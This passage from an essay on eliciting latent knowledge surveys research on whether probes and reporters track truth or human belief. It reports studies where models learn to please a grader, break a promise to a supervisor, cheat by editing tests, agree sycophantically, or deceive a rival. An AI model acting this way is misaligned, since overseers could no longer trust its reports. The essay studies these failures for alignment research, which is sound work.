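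Requiring the interpretation to fit the network's causal structure may not be enough to prevent this. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can map its internal states onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, one exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.

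They also tested language models on completing sentences with a name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should predict "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a flexible enough map, they found a perfect match in untrained models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task at all.

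The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training scenes. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, researchers who used only those scenes and allowed any map could therefore find both algorithms in the same network. But the theorem shows only that such maps exist. As Sutter and colleagues note, it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn them from limited data, or that they would work on new inputs.

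One way to limit the choice is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of internal states but not bend it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that judges whether the objects in two pairs are the same in both or different in both, and finds that linear maps are enough to reveal the algorithm. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiment, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, which suggests that a match found under this restriction reflects something real. But they cite growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

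Simplicity is still a useful guide. As training went on, Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm with simpler and simpler maps. But preferring the simplest map penalizes complexity, and in the hardest cases of ELK the correct translation is itself complicated. Christiano and colleagues warn that in such cases a reporter can easily "make up" the structure researchers hope to find.

Landau and Keren recommend looking at how the rest of the network uses a state, and how this use contributes to success and failure. They mention a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues that makes correlations look even less reliable, because larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and any property researchers might look for.

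The approach that Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about in 2021 was to examine why a reporter's answers fit together. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. The translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each of those facts and a strong connection between them. The simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

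Coherence among the translator's answers is evidence that it has matched the parts of the two models that correspond to the same things in the world, since the coherence would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Coherence among the simulator's answers is much weaker evidence, because its search for a coherent story already explains it. Christiano and colleagues don't yet have a good account of what counts as a "reason" for coherence, or of how training could reward the right reasons.

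## Experiments in which truth and human belief come apart

The vault is a thought experiment, but researchers have trained real networks in settings where the true answer differs from the rewarded one. These experiments are informative only if the experimenter knows the truth without relying on whoever supplies the labels. Most studies therefore use facts that are easy to check, such as sums or capital cities, and deliberately make the labels or the model's answers wrong.

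### Telling the model who is judging

The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, developers prompt the model with a description of a better evaluator than any that appeared in training. To apply this method, the vault's owner would have some scenes labelled carelessly and others carefully, tell the reporter which were which, and then ask for the answer that would satisfy an observer who could not be fooled.

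The more relevant of the two experiments used one-digit addition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, received a sum with a user's answer and had to output whether the user was right. Its reward depended on the evaluator's "suggestibility", s:

| | Model outputs "correct" | Model outputs "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

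If s is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than correcting it. The training prompts described s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The test prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%.

Averaged over nine training runs, the model's rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4% for the other two, respectively. The model learned to follow the description in six of the runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

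This is an easier problem than ELK. Whenever s was below 1, true answers already got the highest reward, so the model saw many training cases that paired a strict evaluator with correct answers, and it only had to extend the pattern. In ELK's vault example, even the most careful labeller gets the hard scenes wrong.

The successful runs seem to have learned to predict what a described evaluator would reward. That is closer to Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, with an adjustable evaluator, than to a direct translator. A reporter trained this way and asked to satisfy an observer nobody could fool might look up whether the diamond is there, or it might simulate an extremely careful person who still had only the video and the actions. One-digit sums can't distinguish these possibilities because a careful person gets them right.

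The other experiment involved a larger extrapolation. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers with four slants, two progressive and two conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked for "UNBIASED" answers, which the training data didn't contain. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. But the original model, before this training, scored 82.0% when given the same instruction, so the labels recovered only part of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. An AI model did the grading, and a related model had written the training answers, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

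### Siding with the grader

Sensitivity to the evaluator is useful when developers choose how to describe the evaluator. It is more worrying when a model forms its own beliefs about what its grader rewards, as in the o3 experiment mentioned earlier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

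They trained two copies of each stage on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing Python code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on them. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style:

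gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

Here logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r)). This scale accounts for how little further a rate near 0% or 100% can move. A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader more than the other party.

The researchers gave two parties conflicting preferences because changing only one party's preference hadn't shown which party the model was following. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style. It was still following the leadership, but a model that followed EU law would have produced the same result.

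The average gap in favour of the grader over 14 sets of coding tasks grew between the earliest stage and the latest, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results on the other two were mixed.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

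| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. Cheating was associated with a larger shift towards the grader's preferred style. In one style comparison, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

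To validate the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and checked whether the test identified that party. It usually did, but in three of four sets of tasks it showed a model trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run, and training on invented documents may change more than the beliefs it targets.

Siding with a grader is different from simulating what a human would believe. The promise experiment tests a conflict between two parties' preferences rather than between a fact and a belief. The grader in the documents is an automated program, and a model can side with the program even if the program has no beliefs. The two behaviors coincide only when the grader is a person who rewards whatever they believe.

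In the fast-screen case, suppose that the reporter also has information about who will score its answer:

| Reporter | Scored by someone who watched the video | Scored by someone who will open the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "No" | "No" |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Reporter that sides with its grader | "Yes" | "No" |

Højmark and colleagues' method could identify the third reporter, because its answer changes with the grader. It couldn't tell the other two apart, because neither answer changes, so a reporter whose answers don't change with the grader could still be a human simulator.

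### A probe is also a reporter

Researchers often try to bypass a model's answers by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A typical probe takes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer and outputs a score for "true". It learns the weights from statements that people have labelled true or false.

A probe is a small reporter. Like the vault's reporter, it reads internal activity and learns from human labels. If the labellers are right about every training statement, a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks what people believe fit the labels equally well. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar objection, that such probes may capture their trainers' labelling choices rather than what the model represents. We can check a map to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but the map doesn't show how the model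 represents the statement.

A probe that computes only a weighted sum can't carry out a long inference about what a person would conclude from a video, but it doesn't need to if the model already contains something like the neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond".

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this ambiguity can mislead. In a simple game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the prescribed answer always matches the true bit, so a probe trained only on ally conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

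The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case with the bit at 1 above a random case with the bit at 0. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. With a rival, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so for any probe trained on allies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals a false answer every time. In the model's final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth, so the information was still there. Someone who mistook the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its low score that the model had erased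 or hidden the truth.

The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 instead of 350, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. And the rival to the truth here is the answer the model is supposed to give, not what some person believes. Still, the problem has the same form as the vault's, and the solution has the same drawback. Training on rival conversations requires knowing the true bit when the model's answer is false, much as the owner would need correct labels for scenes that fool everybody.

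Another of Jayabahu's results is even closer to the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Two probes trained on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.986 for the truth and the other 0.080. Testing on more ally conversations would have shown no difference between them.

Some probes trained on allies do track the truth. In versions of Llama and Mistral that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The layer also matters. In the models where the final-layer probe ranked the truth backwards, probes trained on allies at some earlier layers still recovered the truth perfectly.

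An earlier study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), had found the same pattern across layers. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For questions about capital cities, for example, the model had to treat a region's most populous city as its capital when the prompt contained Bob. The study covered eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

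The hardest test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79 for the correct answer. A probe trained to predict Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method therefore closed about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, working from unrounded figures. When the questions were no harder than the training ones, it closed 89%.

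This is encouraging, because a probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have repeated Bob's mistakes. But Mallen and colleagues point out that the correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so training on those prompts doesn't determine which one a probe learns to predict. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, whereas some in later layers tracked the output. Researchers needed Bob's prompts and an answer key to find out which layers' probes tracked the correct answer.

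The researchers also tried to detect when something had changed, without working out the right answer. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on three sets of questions where the model's behaviour differed less between the two names, which suggests that it was responding to more than the name. The vault's owner could use such a detector to reject a plan even if no reporter could explain what was wrong.

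### What Darwin would have believed

Bob's mistakes follow arbitrary rules, so a closer test of human belief needs falsehoods that real people accepted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gave models the roles of 15 historical characters, some real and some generic. For each character, it compared falsehoods the character would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics the character would have rejected. For Darwin, the accepted falsehoods included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Every statement in both groups is false, so truth can't explain any difference between the groups.

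They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and adjusted the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the model after it had made a false claim, and asked it further questions whose answers depended on that claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in the truth score of the falsehoods | Stands by them when challenged | Reasons from them |
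|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a more thorough method | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods, especially denials and endorsements of historical atrocities.

After the lightest training, the model answered questions about its identity convincingly in character 98% of the time, but the truth scores of the character's false beliefs hardly changed. The model could output what Darwin would have said while its internal activity still distinguished his false beliefs from the truth. With the other two kinds of training, the scores changed more, and the model became much more committed to the falsehoods.

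The direction in the model's activity that separated falsehoods the character accepted from those it rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probes weren't just detecting what the character would accept. Zhu and colleagues had also found separate internal representations of what a story's protagonist believed and what was actually true in the story. A language model can therefore represent both a character's belief and the truth at once, and a reporter could learn to read either.

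However, the experiment separates truth only from what people believed in Darwin's time. The probes learned from statements whose truth is settled today, and people today also reject the aether, so a probe that tracked what an educated person now believes would have given Darwin's claims the same low scores. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether it is true.

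### Doing better than the labels

Another test is to train a model on labels with known mistakes and see whether it is more accurate than the labels, since a simulator would reproduce its labellers' mistakes.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the strong models corrected some of their teachers' errors but not all, so they did better than a pure simulator of the teacher would have. They did better still when the researchers first gave them unsupervised training related to the task, which may have made the right concept easier to find. The remaining errors are worrying because a systematic mistake, such as always agreeing with the user, is a simple rule that a model can learn to fit many labels at once.

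*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests another approach, which starts with no labels and searches for ones that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where people's labels were right 60% of the time, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. It must therefore have differed from the people on at least 20% of the questions, so it wasn't just predicting their answers. The people's labels were perfectly consistent, so consistency would have been a poor guide to whether they were right.

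The method only finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. This failure is harmless, since nobody would expect a model to infer such a preference. It is more dangerous if something other than truth is prominent, because the method may find that instead.

Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction in a model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search could find a direction that tracked whether a character in the prompt agreed with the statement, rather than whether the statement was true. A person who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation, so opinions can satisfy the consistency requirement as well as facts do.

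Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the problem affects many other methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The character's opinion, which is the closest of the three to a human belief, lowered accuracy the most.

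They also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, every kind of method except one, which combined many probes, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The methods that failed included a probe trained with correct labels on easy comparisons of numbers, so correct labels on easy questions didn't guarantee that a probe would track accuracy on harder ones.

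Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. They could see that their methods were following political leaning because they had the fact-checkers' ratings. A developer who used the same methods to find out things people can't check would have nothing to compare the answers with.

### Beyond the answer key

All these experiments are limited to questions that the experimenters could answer themselves. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes this limit explicit. It tested whether a probe could recover what a model normally treats as true while the model was playing a character who denied it. The researchers asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and discarded any question where its answers didn't match the known truth. This filter was sensible, since a probe can't recover knowledge that the model doesn't have, but the researchers could apply it only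 to questions whose answers they already knew.

Mallen and colleagues explain that in a field where human experts struggle, there would be no correct answers to score a method against. Researchers therefore use "sandwiching". They give the method labels from people who know less than the model, or whom they have handicapped, and then experts who know more judge the results. Success in such a test is evidence that the reporter isn't simulating the weaker labellers. A reporter that simulates the experts would also pass, so the test provides no evidence against that possibility.

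A result would support the translator beyond this range only if it showed the reporter answering correctly where the best-informed people were wrong. Suppose the owner records the reporter's answers for 500 scenes in which a team of experts, with every tool available, has concluded that the diamond is safe. The owner then opens all 500 vaults and finds 40 empty. A simulator of the team would have answered "Yes" every time. If the reporter had answered "No" for 38 of the 40 empty vaults and for only a few of the other 460, it couldn't have been simulating those experts.

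That would be strong evidence, much better than any from the experiments above, but only about vaults that somebody could open. A reporter that optimized for its grader's approval might also pass if it predicted an inspection, and then give the answer people wanted about a theft nobody would ever discover. The owner could hide which vaults were due for inspection, but this wouldn't help with plans whose results nobody could ever inspect.

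For those plans, the evidence would have to come from how the reporter works. Researchers would first need to confirm, in scenes they can check, that its answers depend on the diamond and not on what viewers would conclude. They would then need to show that the same internal steps produce its answers in scenes they can't check.

Jayabahu's experiments show why that last step needs its own evidence. When the prompt stated the secret bit, probes trained on both allies and rivals could read it perfectly. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes from the first version scored as low as 0.282 on this one in one model. New probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000, so the bit was still readable, but not in the same way. Probes transferred better between differently worded prompts that required the same inference, scoring 0.93 to 0.98 in the later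 layers of another version of the model.

A model does not necessarily use a feature that a probe can read. When Jayabahu shifted the fully deceptive Gemma model's activations along the direction found by a perfect probe, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the vault example, the feature behind the reporter's "No" would therefore also have to pass the kind of intervention test that Williams suggests.
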